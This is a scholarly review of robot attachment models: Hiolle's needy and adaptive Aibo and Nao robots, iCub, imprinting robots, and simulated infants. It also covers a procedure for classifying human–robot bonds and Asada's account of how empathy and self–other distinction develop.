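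According to the researchers, the independent robot explored more and the needy robot learned more. They inferred the learning from the time the needy robot spent in front of new objects and from its arousal falling from high to medium while it was there. They did not report testing what each robot could recall afterwards. In his thesis, Hiolle wrote more cautiously that the needy robot "spent more time trying to learn".

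In both texts, the researchers insist that neither profile is better. A needy robot suits a task that requires close attention and a person who likes to be involved, while an independent one suits a large space or a busy person. Nothing in the experiments contradicts this. But the automated caregiver always answered, so the experiments don't show the main disadvantage of a needy robot, which is that it depends on a caregiver who may not answer.

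### How people treated the two robots

A robot that depends on care needs people willing to provide it. To find out whether they would, Hiolle and colleagues took the Aibo to the London Science Museum for three days and recruited 21 adults aged 19 to 60, most of them women. Each person sat on the play mat and spent three minutes with a needy Aibo and three with an independent one. Half met the needy robot first, and nobody was told how the two differed. In their instructions, the researchers compared the robot to a child and explained that it barked and looked around when overexcited, and that stroking its back or showing it a face would calm it.

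After each session, the participants rated the robot on five-point scales. They enjoyed the needy robot more (3.85 against 2.71) and found it easier to interact with (3.45 against 2.09). They also reported being more willing to assist it (3.56 against 3.00) and rated it less autonomous (2.67 against 3.55). Predictability was the only rating that did not differ significantly. The difference in autonomy came from participants under 30, since older participants rated the two robots about the same.

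People's behaviour was less clear-cut than what they said. The Aibo's sensors registered somewhat more touching of the needy robot, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. An independent coder who did not know the hypotheses watched about 100 seconds of video for signs of affection and roughness. People restrained or roughly handled the needy robot significantly less. They also made more affectionate gestures towards it, but this difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.07).

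People may not have been responding to the robot's need. The needy Aibo also reacted faster to toys and touch, and participants rated its reactivity 3.43 against 2.16. They may have preferred a robot that did something when they played with it. The researchers thought reactivity was the most likely reason for the gentler handling, and they proposed a comparison with a robot that moved at random. A robot that reacted quickly but never called for help would separate the two explanations more directly.

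### Robots that adapt to their caregivers

Real caregivers are neither always available nor always absent, so Hiolle and colleagues gave the Nao a way to change its own profile. They added a variable, responsiveness, which estimates how reliably the human answers. It resembles an internal working model reduced to one number. The program updates it only while the robot is looking for a human:

$$\mathrm{Resp}(t)=\begin{cases}\mathrm{Resp}(t-1)+\alpha_{resp}\,(1-\mathrm{Resp}(t-1)) & \text{if } \mathrm{Comf}(t)>0.1\\[1ex] \mathrm{Resp}(t-1)-\alpha_{resp}\,(1-\mathrm{Resp}(t-1)) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

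Responsiveness then sets the two comfort parameters:

$$\beta_h=0.7+0.3\,(1-\mathrm{Resp}),\qquad \tau_h=3+7\,(1-\mathrm{Resp})$$

When responsiveness is 1, these formulas give exactly the needy settings. As responsiveness falls, comfort builds up more slowly and lasts longer, so the robot becomes more independent.

The rule for unanswered calls cannot be right as printed. Responsiveness starts at 0.5 and α_resp is 0.03, so each unanswered step increases the gap between responsiveness and 1 by 3 per cent. After 24 steps, or about seven seconds of searching, responsiveness falls below zero. The trace rate then rises above 1, so any remaining comfort would grow while nobody was there. The researchers state that responsiveness stays between 0 and 1, so their program probably limited the value or used a different formula. Hiolle repeated the equation when he described this experiment in his thesis,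 but for a later robot he used a rule under which responsiveness falls towards a minimum of 0.1. He also dropped the time window because he had found that it made very little difference.

In the third Nao experiment, the experimenter played the caregiver and alternated between answering promptly and ignoring the robot. There were five runs, all on the crowded table, and the researchers again showed one typical run. For about the first 140 seconds he answered every call, and the robot's estimate of his responsiveness rose. After 150 seconds he stopped. The robot called at about 170 and 240 seconds, got no answer, and lowered its estimate. When he comforted it again at about 320 seconds, the effect lasted much longer than before, and the robot went off to explore. The mechanism worked as its designers intended, but with only five runs and a caregiver who knew what should happen, the experiment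 was more a demonstration than a test.

The equations also limit the effect of neglect. Responsiveness affects only the two settings that control how comfort builds up and fades. If nobody ever comforts the robot, comfort stays at zero whatever their values. A completely neglected robot would therefore call exactly as often as it did at the start. It would become more independent only in that any comfort it later received would last longer.

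Hiolle's later robot was a Nao that played a toddler and had to find food. Its arousal rose when its hunger went unsatisfied, and high arousal gradually made it switch from looking for food to looking for a human. The switch took about 10 seconds if the robot estimated that the human was highly responsive and about 50 seconds if it expected little help. It kept itself fed less well when its estimate did not match the experimenter's behaviour. This gives some support to the view that neither early nor late help-seeking is better in general, since seeking help early works well only if people respond.

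Tanevska, Rea and colleagues (2020), in *A Socially Adaptable Framework for Human-Robot Interaction*, adapted the model for the humanoid robot iCub and tested it with 26 people. In their version, iCub is designed to keep its comfort within a range, and there is no arousal variable. Faces, touch and toys raise comfort, which decays when iCub is alone. After about a minute and a half without attention, comfort reaches a critical threshold and iCub calls for its caretaker. If the person ignores the call, iCub withdraws for 20 seconds and restores its comfort by simulating its own stimulation. After a minute and a half of intense attention, comfort reaches an upper threshold and iCub turns away.

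In an adaptive session, iCub changed its settings each time it reached a threshold so that it could tolerate more solitude or more attention next time. The published numbers have a problem similar to the Nao's. Without attention, comfort is multiplied by 0.998 at each step, and an unmet need supposedly adds 0.005 to that multiplier. The first adjustment would raise it to 1.003, making comfort grow while iCub was alone. Tanevska and colleagues report that two adjustments extended the time iCub could spend alone from 1.5 to 7.5 minutes, so the real increment must have been smaller.

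Each participant had two 12-minute sessions, one with the adaptive iCub and one with a version whose settings stayed fixed. Half of them started with each version. In the middle four minutes of a session, the participant had to solve a number puzzle while iCub still needed attention. In the usable data, which came from 24 people, iCub reached a threshold 68 times. Too little attention caused all but two of these, so the study hardly tested the response to too much. When people started with the fixed version, iCub reached a threshold noticeably more often in that session than in the adaptive one. When they started with the adaptive version, it did so about equally often in both sessions.

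Adaptation had no detectable effect on how people felt about the robot. Their ratings of iCub's likeability and of their closeness to it rose significantly over the visit, but the order of the sessions made no significant difference. When asked which session they preferred, 77 per cent chose the second, whichever version it had been.

Tanevska and colleagues argue that adaptation nevertheless changed behaviour, because people who met the fixed version first interacted much more during the puzzle in their second, adaptive session. Practice could also explain this increase. People who met the adaptive version first interacted about as much during the puzzle when iCub later stopped adapting. If adaptation had kept them involved, their interaction should have dropped. The evidence is stronger that people generally respond when a robot asks for care, as they did in the museum. All but two of the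 participants whose iCub called for attention answered it at least once.

### Comparison with infant crying

The adaptive Nao becomes needier when its caregiver answers promptly. In *Infant Crying and Maternal Responsiveness* (1972), Silvia Bell and Mary Ainsworth reported the opposite in infants. They followed 26 mothers and their babies through the first year and found that babies whose mothers had responded promptly and consistently cried less later on and developed more ways of communicating without crying. The finding surprised psychologists who expected answering a cry to reward it and so lead to more crying.

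Later evidence is less favourable to Bell and Ainsworth. In a 1991 study, Hubbard and van IJzendoorn followed 50 infants through their first nine months and found that the more bouts of crying a mother ignored in the first nine weeks, the less often her baby cried in the next nine weeks. They later suggested that leaving minor fussing alone may help an infant learn to cope with mild distress. Bilgin and Wolke followed 178 infants in a 2020 study and found no sign that leaving babies to cry had made their attachment less secure at 18 months. All these studies are observational, and a mother's responses depend partly on how much and how urgently her baby cries, so none of them establishes the effects of prompt care.

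The Nao's behaviour therefore conflicts with the classic finding and fits the 1991 one better. But it is not evidence for either, because the designers chose the direction of the effect. If they had written Resp instead of (1 − Resp) in the formulas for the comfort parameters, prompt care would have made the robot more independent. They chose this direction because they wanted a robot that would ask for more attention from people who gave it readily and leave other people alone, which does not require infants to work the same way.

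The resemblance to an avoidant infant is also superficial. The infant's calm can hide distress, whereas the arousal of the Nao whose calls have been ignored really does stay low for longer after it receives comfort, and the robot calls whenever its arousal reaches 0.6.

The larger difference is that an infant who has learned that someone usually comes might be able to wait, because the expectation is reassuring. The Nao lacks this mechanism, since its equation for arousal does not include responsiveness. A new object arouses a robot with a perfectly reliable caregiver as much as one with an unreliable caregiver, and the first robot then gets less lasting relief from each touch. If responsiveness also slowed the rise of arousal, the robot might call less often as it came to trust its caregiver, as Bell and Ainsworth's infants did. Researchers could then compare the two versions with records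 of how infants' crying changes over months. That would be a harder test of the model against development than any run so far, the longest of which lasted 12 minutes.

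## When comfort-seeking counts as attachment

The exploring Nao looks for a human when its arousal is high and settles when it finds one. An infant does much the same with her father, but so does a lost tourist with the nearest police officer. The tourist is not attached to the officer, because anyone else who knew the streets could have helped just as well. Whether the robot is more like the infant or the tourist depends on what attachment requires beyond seeking comfort.

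### The criteria, and whose bond they describe

Ainsworth's four signs of attachment are proximity-seeking, safe haven, secure base and separation distress. All four can be described without mentioning a particular person, so the requirement that they concern one individual, whom nobody else can simply replace, is a separate criterion.

Ainsworth (1989) listed the criteria that distinguish attachments from other affectional bonds, and *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads* (Khan and Blagrove, 2026) starts from her list. She called a bond "affectional" if it lasts, concerns a particular figure, matters emotionally, makes the individual want to stay close, and causes distress when the two are forced apart. It is an attachment only if the individual also seeks security and comfort from that figure and uses them as a base for exploring. A person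 can therefore miss a dear friend badly without being attached to them in Ainsworth's sense.

Time spent together does not make a bond specific to one person. In the first study to follow infants as their attachments formed, the person an infant preferred was not reliably the one who provided most of the routine care.

Most researchers study people's bonds to robots, whereas the Nao's possible bond is to a person. Rabb, Law and colleagues (2022), in *An Attachment Framework for Human-Robot Interaction*, separate the two and study only robots as attachment figures, because they think robots exist to meet human needs. The robot seal Paro, for example, may behave as if it wanted care, but its makers intended it to support the people who stroke it. Someone who dotes on Paro has taken the caregiver's role, but their devotion isn't evidence that the seal is attached to them.

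Khan and Blagrove also exclude attachment modelled inside a machine. Their criteria can still be applied to a robot's attachment to a person, since most of them concern behaviour. Psychologists have extended the criteria from infants and parents to dogs and owners, and to believers and God, by keeping them fixed and changing the attachment figure. Emotional significance, which researchers establish by asking the person, is the only criterion that does not transfer to a robot.

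### A spectrum and a procedure

Rabb and colleagues place attachments on a spectrum. A strong attachment meets all four standard criteria to a high degree, while a weak one meets only a few of them, or all four only slightly. The researchers wanted to include people's ties to pets, treasured objects and deities, and to clear up a confusion over terms. Many studies of human–robot interaction had used the design writer Donald Norman's definition of attachment to an object as the sum of one's experiences with it. Readers then took the results as evidence of attachment in the psychological sense, which is much more demanding.

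Khan and Blagrove accept the four criteria but object to combining them into a single spectrum. A spectrum makes sense if the parts of a bond vary together, and they cite research on animals and people in which the parts vary separately. One partner may calm a person physically without being preferred to any other, while another may be preferred without having a calming effect. Placing both in the middle of a spectrum would hide this difference. The criticism is a little unfair to Rabb and colleagues, who examine each criterion before they place a bond and call their account multi-dimensional. But describing a bond only as "fairly weak" still leaves readers unable to tell which criteria it meets.

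Khan and Blagrove's alternative is a procedure that asks four questions about a given person and robot:

- Is there a lasting tie that matters to the person, with contact they seek voluntarily and distress at an actual interruption?
- Does the person prefer this robot to a matched alternative, ideally an identical unit with which they have no history?
- Which of the person's bodily or emotional states, such as their response to stress, does this robot regulate?
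- Does the person seek this robot under threat, and does their exploring depend on whether it is available?

A claim of attachment requires a yes to the questions about the tie, the preference and security. Bodily regulation is optional. What Khan and Blagrove call an affective social bond requires regulation but not security. They record "not tested" separately from "not met", so a study that never offered a second robot isn't counted as having found no preference. The possible verdicts follow, with examples from the sample of published studies they classified.

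| Verdict | What the evidence establishes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment | Lasting tie, preference and security | None in the sample |
| Affective social bond | Lasting tie, preference and regulation | None in the sample |
| Affiliative preference | Lasting tie and preference | Owners who paid a repair firm to keep their own Aibo running |
| Affectional tie | Lasting tie only | Families, 18 out of 19 of whom still had their robot four years after a trial |
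| Non-specific regulation | Bodily changes with a robot present, but no evidence that it has to be this one | Care-home residents whose stress-hormone levels improved after two robot seals arrived |
| No relationship to classify | No lasting tie | Participants who rated their bond with a robot after two speeches of under three minutes |

A 2026 study by Nozawa and colleagues shows how the procedure handles a difficult case. Families kept a robot at home for a week, and the researchers then briefly separated mother and child while recording their heart activity. The children touched the robot more during the separation, as one would expect if it was a safe haven, the term used in the study's title. Khan and Blagrove nevertheless classify this as non-specific regulation, because the study compared children who had a robot with children who had none. It did not offer any child a second robot,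 so any robot of that kind might have had the same effect. They suggest giving each child their own robot and an identical but unfamiliar one, and varying which is available.

Khan and Blagrove do not always hold the evidence to the same standard. The Aibo owners turned down newer models, which are not matched alternatives. Bomb-disposal operators who refused a functionally identical replacement for their own machine come closer to meeting the required test, yet Khan and Blagrove credit them only with an affectional tie because the evidence of their refusals came from later interviews. The evidence about the Aibo owners also came partly from interviews, though those owners had at least spent money on their preference. Khan and Blagrove acknowledge that they accepted evidence short of their full design standards, so other researchers might well classify some of these cases differently.

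### Replacing the exploring robot's caregiver

Here the exploring Nao is the one that might be attached. Bowlby included unfamiliar surroundings among the conditions that activate attachment, so high arousal from new objects is a reasonable trigger. The search for a face and the calm that follows give the robot a simple form of safe haven. The robot also shows some proximity-seeking, although it turns its head towards people and does not walk over to them.

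A secure base is harder to find in the Nao's behavior. An infant explores more freely because her father is in the room, even if he is doing nothing. The Nao explores more after someone touches it or shows it a face, but it has no variable for whether that person is still around. It also shows no separation distress. If the caregiver leaves while the robot is studying a familiar cube, its arousal does not change, and it will detect the absence only when it next searches for a face.

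The robot's comfort-seeking is not specific to its caregiver at all. Hiolle and colleagues used a standard face detector, which detects whether there is a face in the image but not whose it is. The touch sensors on the robot's head likewise register contact without identifying the person. If a stranger took the caregiver's place and responded at the same moments, the touch and face signals would be the same, so the robot's comfort, arousal and behaviour would follow the same course. The researchers had in effect already made a more drastic replacement by having a program set these signals instead of a human.

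The adaptive version does no better, because it keeps a single estimate of responsiveness for everyone. If a caregiver answers promptly for two minutes, the estimate rises, and the higher estimate also applies to a stranger who then takes over. If the stranger ignores the robot, the estimate falls, and the lower estimate applies to the caregiver when they return. An internal working model of a particular person cannot work this way. In the terms of Khan and Blagrove's procedure, the Nao shows non-specific regulation, as the tourist does.

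To turn this into attachment, a designer would first have to make the robot recognize individual people by face, voice or some other feature. The robot would then need to record how well each person's attention had relieved it, and that record would have to change the effect of their touch. For example, the program could multiply the touch and face signals by 1 for the caregiver and 0.2 for a stranger. With the needy robot's settings, one step of touch and face would then produce a comfort of 0.5 from the caregiver but only 0.1 from the stranger, too little to stop the unfamiliar scene from raising arousal. The robot would also have to keep searching after finding a stranger's face if the caregiver might still be found. The caregiver's departure would have to raise arousal by itself, and their quiet presence would have to slow its rise. The records would need to last between sessions, which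 also matters for whether the robot has a lasting self.

A designer could fake much of this by entering the caregiver's photograph and a high weight, so the weights would have to come from the robot's own history. They also shouldn't simply count hours of contact, because infants do not reliably choose the person who looks after them most. Khan and Blagrove describe a robot that has part of what is needed. In this 2024 model by Maroto-Gómez and colleagues, simulated oxytocin, vasopressin and dopamine change the robot's social behaviour according to its history with a particular user.

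A fair test is easier to run with robots than with infants. Two identical robots could each grow up with a different person. Each robot would then face a table of new objects alone, with its own caregiver, and with the other robot's caregiver, with both caregivers staying silent. Khan and Blagrove recommend a similar comparison for people, based on experiments in which dogs tried to solve a problem with or without their owners. If each robot explored more with its own caregiver than with the other person, a secure base would be a good explanation. Since each person would be the caregiver of one robot and a stranger to the other, one person's gentler touch or more easily detected face could not account for the result.

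### Robots that imprint

Some earlier robots did learn to stay close to something. In imprinting, a young bird forms a bond with an object it meets early in life, usually its mother, and follows it. Konrad Lorenz's greylag geese famously followed Lorenz. Blanchard and Cañamero (2005), in *From Imprinting to Adaptation*, built a model of this process on a Koala, a wheeled robot with a ring of infrared sensors. When they switched the robot on, it learned a goal from its sensor readings, and from then on it moved so as to get that reading back:

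$$G(t)=G(t-1)+\eta(t)\,\bigl(P(t)-G(t-1)\bigr)$$

Here *P* is the current perception, *G* is the goal, and the learning rate η starts at 1 and falls with time. If η is 1 divided by the number of readings so far, the goal is their average. If the first reading is 400 and the second is 600, for example, the goal starts at 400 and moves to 500. By the hundredth reading, a difference of 200 moves it by only 2. The robot's goal therefore changes easily just after "hatching" and becomes harder to change later, but the imprinting period has no fixed end.

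The researchers ran ten tests with a cardboard box near the robot at hatching and ten with the box further away. They then moved the box. In each condition, the robot's goal fluctuated at first and then stabilised, and the robot followed the box or backed away from it to restore the distance it had learned. A person worked as well as the box, but the researchers analysed the box tests because their results were clearer.

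This is proximity-seeking in its simplest form. The Koala robot's only information about its "parent" is one number, the average reading of its front sensors. Imprinting in birds also involves recognising what is familiar about the object, as the biologist Patrick Bateson emphasised, but the Koala has no features to recognise, so any object at the right distance can serve as its "parent".

Comfort improved the model in one respect. Blanchard and Cañamero proposed making the learning rate depend on how good the robot's internal condition was at the time:

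$$\eta(t)=\frac{c(t)}{\sum_{i\le t}c(i)}$$

Comfort *c* ranges from 0 to 1, and touch raises it. If the robot faces a wall for ten steps with a comfort of 0.1 and somebody then strokes it, raising comfort to 1, the learning rate at that step is ½, whereas the plain average would give 1/11. Pleasant encounters therefore count for more than dull ones. The formula can also be raised to different powers, which gives the robot several goals that change at different speeds. Blanchard and Cañamero wanted several goals because an affectionate caretaker might be replaced by a colder, more distant one. A robot with a single unchangeable goal would then keep approaching too closely and be, in their words, "permanently miserable".

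The 2005 robot did not have to learn how to follow, because a table specified which movement would correct which error. Hiolle and Cañamero (2007), in *Developing Sensorimotor Associations Through Attachment Bonds*, removed this table. Their Koala robot began with random links between three situations (too near, too far and just right) and two actions (forwards and backwards). A link grew stronger when its action reduced the error and weaker when the error increased.

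The caregiver's pace affected what the robot learned. When the experimenter approached slowly, backing away reduced the error, so the robot learned to back away. When he rushed at the robot, the error grew even while it was correctly backing away, so it briefly unlearned the right response. The researchers add that a robot whose caregiver kept retreating would never learn to follow. When they also allowed the robot to turn, it sometimes alternated between left and right, or between forwards and backwards, and it sometimes needed the experimenter to move to an easier position. Hiolle and Cañamero therefore showed that, with some help from a person, a robot can learn how to stay close, but they had programmed in the drive to do so.

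In their 2006 paper on attachment bonds for human-like robots, Cañamero, Blanchard and Nadel argued that robots should develop through interaction with people, without needing constant instruction. Hiolle and colleagues cite the paper for the warning that a robot with too much autonomy might behave "selfishly" and become detached from its users. An attachment bond was supposed to prevent this by giving the robot a reason to stay involved with a person. This is a good reason to build attachment into a robot, but a robot that follows whatever stands 40 centimetres away has made little progress towards it. Neither Koala robot could become securely or avoidantly attached, because its goal is to maintain a set distance and it has no expectations about whether anyone will help.

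### Simulated infants

Secure and avoidant patterns have appeared mainly in simulations. Dean Petters simulated infants and their caregivers using two internal variables, Anxiety and Warmth. Anxiety rose when the infant judged its situation unfamiliar or unsafe, and Warmth reflected good interactions with the caregiver. At each moment, the infant weighed its goals and acted on the strongest, so high Anxiety sent it towards the caregiver. Whether the caregiver then provided Warmth depended on its sensitivity, which was a fixed number. Hiolle and colleagues report that clear categories of behaviour emerged, and that researchers believe these correspond to Ainsworth's.

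Petters set the caregiver's sensitivity by hand. In some versions of the model, the infant learned from whether its earlier attempts to regulate its variables had succeeded, so it could acquire an attachment pattern through experience. In the others, differences between infants came from the settings. Hiolle and colleagues criticized this work for treating attachment separately from exploration and its role in development. They meant their Nao robot to address this, so each model covers something the other leaves out.

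Stevens and Zhang based their 2009 model on physiology. A caregiver's comfort releases the infant's own opioids, which soothe it, and a shortage of opioids makes the infant seek the caregiver. Their differential equations include terms for how strong the opioid effect is, how long it lasts, how responsive the caregiver is and how often the two interact. A second system, for arousal, opposes the opioid system. They simulated the episodes of the Strange Situation and found that different ranges of parameter values produced different attachment patterns. Because the parameters set the pattern, the model shows how a given infant would behave with a given caregiver, but the infant does not become avoidant by learning that nobody comes.

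Comfort-seeking counts as attachment in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivators of Attachment under Active Inference*, a 2018 model by David Cittern and colleagues. Active inference is a theory that an agent perceives, learns and acts to reduce free energy, roughly the mismatch between what it expects to sense and what it senses. The simulated infant expects its internal stress to be low and learns how going to the caregiver affects that stress. The same learning process produced secure, avoidant and ambivalent patterns, depending on how the caregiver affected the infant's stress. The infant learned its own response to each caregiver, whose behaviour the modellers had chosen.

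Cittern and colleagues also produced disorganised attachment by adding misleading emotional signals to a caregiver who consistently made the infant's stress worse. The infant would do better to keep away, but the signals kept making it seem that approaching might be informative, so the infant never settled on a consistent strategy. With an inconsistent caregiver, the same kind of signal could instead push the infant towards an ambivalent pattern.

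Research on social buffering, the weakening of a body's stress response when a particular partner is present, studies what a bond does once it exists. Khan, who co-wrote the 2026 procedure, and Cañamero modelled it in 2022 with a small society of simulated agents that had to survive in difficult environments. Simulated cortisol represented stress. Simulated oxytocin, released through friendly contact with a bonded partner, reduced cortisol in the short term and adjusted the agent's tolerance of stress in the long term. Support from partners could regulate stress, but whether it helped in the long run depended on how early interactions had gone and how harsh the surroundings were. The model did not produce secure or avoidant types, since it began with agents that already shared bonds. It distinguishes partners from other agents, which the Nao does not, but it does not explain how an agent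 would come to prefer one partner.

A simulation with only one caregiver cannot settle that question either, because the infant has nobody else to turn to and its bond looks specific by default. The simulation would have to introduce a second, equally responsive caregiver after the bond had formed to show whether the infant had learned about the first caregiver in particular or about caregivers in general.

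### A robot in the Strange Situation

The roboticist Frédéric Kaplan asked in 2001 whether a robot would ever pass Ainsworth's Strange Situation test. Hiolle and Cañamero took up his suggestion that researchers could use the test to compare artificial architectures and study how an attachment bond affects a robot's development.

The test combines most of the criteria, and the existing robots would do badly on it. In Ainsworth's playroom, the exploring Nao would go on looking at the toys after its caregiver left. If it then became overwhelmed, comfort from a stranger would fully calm it. Its arousal would be low when the caregiver returned, so it would take no notice. An observer using Ainsworth's scoring sheet might well class it as avoidant, although its calm, unlike an avoidant infant's, would not hide distress. The imprinted Koala would follow its caregiver, but would then settle in front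 of the stranger if the stranger stood at the right distance.

A robot could also appear securely attached without having formed a bond. With a face recogniser and a short script, it could whine when one person left, refuse comfort from anybody else and cheer up when that person returned. It could do this on its first day, before that person had done anything for it. Ainsworth designed the Strange Situation to distinguish kinds of attachment among infants who had spent a year with their caregivers, so a bond could largely be taken for granted. A robot may have no bond, so the researcher needs to know how its preference developed as well as how it scored. A pass would be convincing if the robot began with no preference, acquired one through being cared for, and would have acquired a different one with a different caregiver.

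Even then, infants might become attached in some other way, because simulations built on different mechanisms have all produced patterns resembling Ainsworth's. Petters used competing goals, Stevens and Zhang used opioids, and Cittern and colleagues used the reduction of free energy. These models cannot all have reproduced the infant's mechanism unless they describe it at different levels. A model with several adjustable parameters can also match a handful of categories fairly easily.

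How much this matters depends on what the model is for. Hiolle and colleagues write that they studied attachment "in a robot-centric manner", mainly to make robots learn better and to improve people's experience of them. For those purposes, it doesn't matter whether attachment works differently in infants. Modellers can also reply that Bowlby's theory describes a control system, not a particular chemical or circuit, and that Khan and Blagrove likewise define attachment by what it does. On this view, a machine that develops such a system, directed at one person, would have the mechanism at the level the theory describes.

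This reply is persuasive about whether a robot is attached, but it does not help explain how infants become attached. For that, the models need to predict something beyond the categories they were built to reproduce. The opioid model has some support here, because Panksepp and colleagues reported in 1978 that opiates relieve separation distress, a finding that Petters's Anxiety and Warmth variables neither predict nor exclude. Cittern and colleagues predicted which kinds of misleading signal from a caregiver lead to ambivalent attachment. Psychologists could test this by recording the signals that parents give, months before their children enter the Strange Situation.

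## The proposal that empathy and self–other distinction develop together

A robot attached to one person would have to tell that person from everyone else, but it might still be unable to tell that person's distress from its own. If its distress variable rises whenever its caregiver cries, and its program doesn't record why, the robot will seek comfort for itself, as it does with any other distress. Asada proposes that the ability to tell one's own feelings from another's develops alongside empathy, through the same interactions with a caregiver. He explains both by synchrony, which means coordinating the timing of one's own activity with that of something or someone else.

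### Three stages of self and seven steps of empathy

Asada describes three stages of the self, partly following the psychologist Ulric Neisser, and regards them as continuous. At each stage, the infant or robot coordinates with something new and gains another way to control that coordination.

| Stage | Partner | Form of synchrony | What the agent gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecological self | Objects, through beating, knocking and reaching | A locked rhythm | Entrainment, or settling into a shared rhythm |
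| Interpersonal self | A caregiver, through passing a ball or calling to each other | Turn-taking | Inhibition, or holding back while the other acts |
| Social self | Different people in succession, and imagined objects | Leaving one partner's rhythm for another's | Switching |

A locked rhythm and turn-taking differ in phase, the position of each partner in the cycle. Suppose an infant bangs the table every two seconds. If her father bangs at the same moments, the phase difference is zero. If he bangs one second after her, half a cycle later, the difference is 180 degrees and they are taking turns. To keep taking turns, she has to hold back while he bangs. Asada places the first explicit representation of another person at this turn-taking stage.

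The infant does not have that representation when the interpersonal stage begins. According to Asada, infants at first take a caregiver's actions for their own, partly because their senses are too immature to separate the two. As the caregiver helps less, the infant comes to treat the caregiver's part as different from her own. Later she learns to switch from one partner's rhythm to another's, for example when her father leaves and her sister arrives. Asada thinks the same skill lets a child coordinate with things that are not there, as in a pretend phone call. He expects inhibition and switching to emerge from the earlier stages without a designer adding them, but he does not specify how.

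Seven steps of empathy run alongside these stages. A girl at a playgroup might watch a boy fall over and howl. At step 1, she makes no distinction between herself and anyone else. By step 4, she has moved through emotional contagion to affective and cognitive empathy. With contagion, she howls too and wants her own father. With affective empathy, she is upset and looks at the boy, and with cognitive empathy she may work out that the blood on his knee has frightened him. In Asada's scheme, her emotion matches his up to this point.

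At step 5, sympathy or compassion, she understands that he is in pain but stays calm enough to bring him a toy. At step 6, her own emotion divides into one she feels and one she observes as if from outside. Asada's example is the enjoyment of sad music, in which a listener perceives sadness and feels pleasure. At step 7, groups take the place of individuals, and she can feel the opposite of what someone else feels. If the boy belongs to a rival group, she may envy his successes or feel schadenfreude, pleasure that he fell.

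Asada's numbered steps are imprecise in places. He does not say exactly where contagion ends and empathy begins, and he introduces sympathy at step 5 in one passage and at step 4 in another.

### The argument, and whether it is circular

Asada argues that emotional contagion requires no distinction between self and other. He cites an experiment in which a mouse watched another receive electric shocks along with a tone. The observer later froze at the tone, although it had never received a shock. He argues that empathy does require the distinction, because an empathic agent has to represent the feeling as the other's. The agent develops this distinction through synchrony and turn-taking with a caregiver. Once it can also control its own emotion, it can respond with a feeling that differs from the other's.

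The claim that empathy requires self–other distinction is partly a matter of definition. Asada restricts affective and cognitive empathy to animals with self-awareness, such as primates, elephants and dolphins. A few pages later, he reproduces a table that lists rodents and birds as having affective empathy, because it includes emotional contagion, which his own definition excludes. A mouse that catches another's fear without registering whose fear it is would therefore count as empathising under the table's definition but not under Asada's, and no experiment with mice would settle which definition to use.

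Asada's definition also risks circularity. If empathy means sharing someone's feeling while knowing that it is theirs, an agent must already distinguish self from other to empathise, so it cannot acquire that distinction by empathising. Asada avoids this problem by starting from contagion. He also writes that self–other discrimination "promotes vicariousness", so in his account the distinction helps empathy develop, but he does not claim that empathy creates it.

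But this gives shared affect a very small role. Contagion makes two individuals alike, which makes it hard to learn the difference between them. If a baby's distress always matches her sister's, nothing in the two signals indicates that there are two people. She could learn more when her feelings differ from someone else's, for instance when she is howling and her father's face is calm. Similarly, when two bangs always coincide, their timing gives no clue to who made which, whereas in turn-taking one partner acts while the other is still. A learner could therefore learn the distinction from departures from synchrony rather than from synchrony itself. Synchrony may help by making the departures easier to notice.

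On this reading of the proposal, an infant learns to separate her actions from her father's by taking turns with him, and then extends the distinction to feelings. The proposal depends on that extension, but Asada gives no mechanism for it. One possible mechanism is that a caregiver copies the infant's expression in exaggerated form, so the infant sees a face both like and unlike her own.

Evidence from brain damage suggests another difficulty. Asada reports that patients with lesions in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex have trouble with cognitive empathy, and those with lesions in the inferior frontal gyrus with affective empathy. If each can fail without the other, cognitive empathy probably does not depend on affective empathy in adults, though affective empathy might still develop first in childhood. Asada discusses a hypothesis that the two are separable, complementary systems, which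 fits awkwardly with a single developmental sequence in which an agent reaches one through the other.

### What newborns can tell apart

For his first step, Asada assumes that infants start without any distinction between self and other. The best-known evidence against this comes from rooting, the reflex by which a baby turns towards a touch on the cheek. In *Differential rooting response by neonates*, Rochat and Hespos observed how five newborns and eleven four-week-olds responded when their own hand happened to touch their cheek and when an experimenter touched it with an index finger. Georgie, Schillaci and Hafner (2019) report in *An interdisciplinary overview of developmental indices and behavioral measures* that the infants rooted almost three times as often at the experimenter's touch. The usual explanation is that only their own touch caused sensation in both hand and cheek, as happens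 when a foetus touches its face.

Five newborns are a small sample, and a simple reflex could explain the result if sensation in the hand suppresses rooting. Still, the infants' nervous systems evidently responded differently to the two events. Rochat, in *Early Development of Body Representations*, concludes from this and other work that infants are not born in a state of "un-differentiation with the environment".

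A second experiment is harder to interpret. New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) reported that the researcher Filippetti had shown newborns a video of a paintbrush stroking another baby while a brush also stroked them. The newborns watched longer when the strokes coincided, but not when she turned the video upside down. Filippetti took this as a sign that the ingredients of body awareness are present at birth, but conceded that it did not prove the infants identified themselves. The result could also mean that the newborns mistook the baby on the screen for themselves because the strokes coincided, in which case synchrony had blurred the line between self and other.

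The evidence also reveals a tension in Asada's terms. The idea of an ecological self draws heavily on the work of the psychologist James Gibson, and Rochat and Striano (2000) quote his remark that "One perceives the environment and coperceives oneself." They argue that if he was right, any organism that perceives and acts flexibly also perceives itself in doing so. An ecological self would then exist from the first act of perception, whereas Asada says it develops from a state without discrimination.

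Newborns do not yet have the full distinction between self and other. Georgie and colleagues describe a study in which researchers attached a small buzzer to different parts of infants' bodies. At three to four months, the infants moved their whole bodies in response. They came to reach for the buzzing limb only between four and twelve months.

For empathy, it matters more whether newborns distinguish their own distress from another's. In 1982, Martin and Clark played recordings of crying to newborns. Calm babies tended to cry when they heard another newborn but hardly reacted to their own recorded cries. Contagious crying, the standard example of undifferentiated emotion, is therefore not entirely undifferentiated. But the babies may have been used to the sound of their own voices, which would not require understanding whose distress they were hearing.

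Researchers also dispute whether newborns can match another person's body to their own. In 1977, Meltzoff and Moore reported that infants of two to three weeks copied an adult who stuck out his tongue or opened his mouth. Pitti (2018), in *Ideas from Developmental Robotics and Embodied AI on the Questions of Ethics*, still describes imitation as rooted in the genes and present from birth. However, Oostenbroek and colleagues tested 106 infants at four ages between one and nine weeks and in 2016 reported finding no imitation. The infants made the gestures just as often after seeing something else. Meltzoff and others reanalysed the data and disagreed. Until the dispute is resolved, roboticists would do better to assume that infants have to learn the match between self and other.

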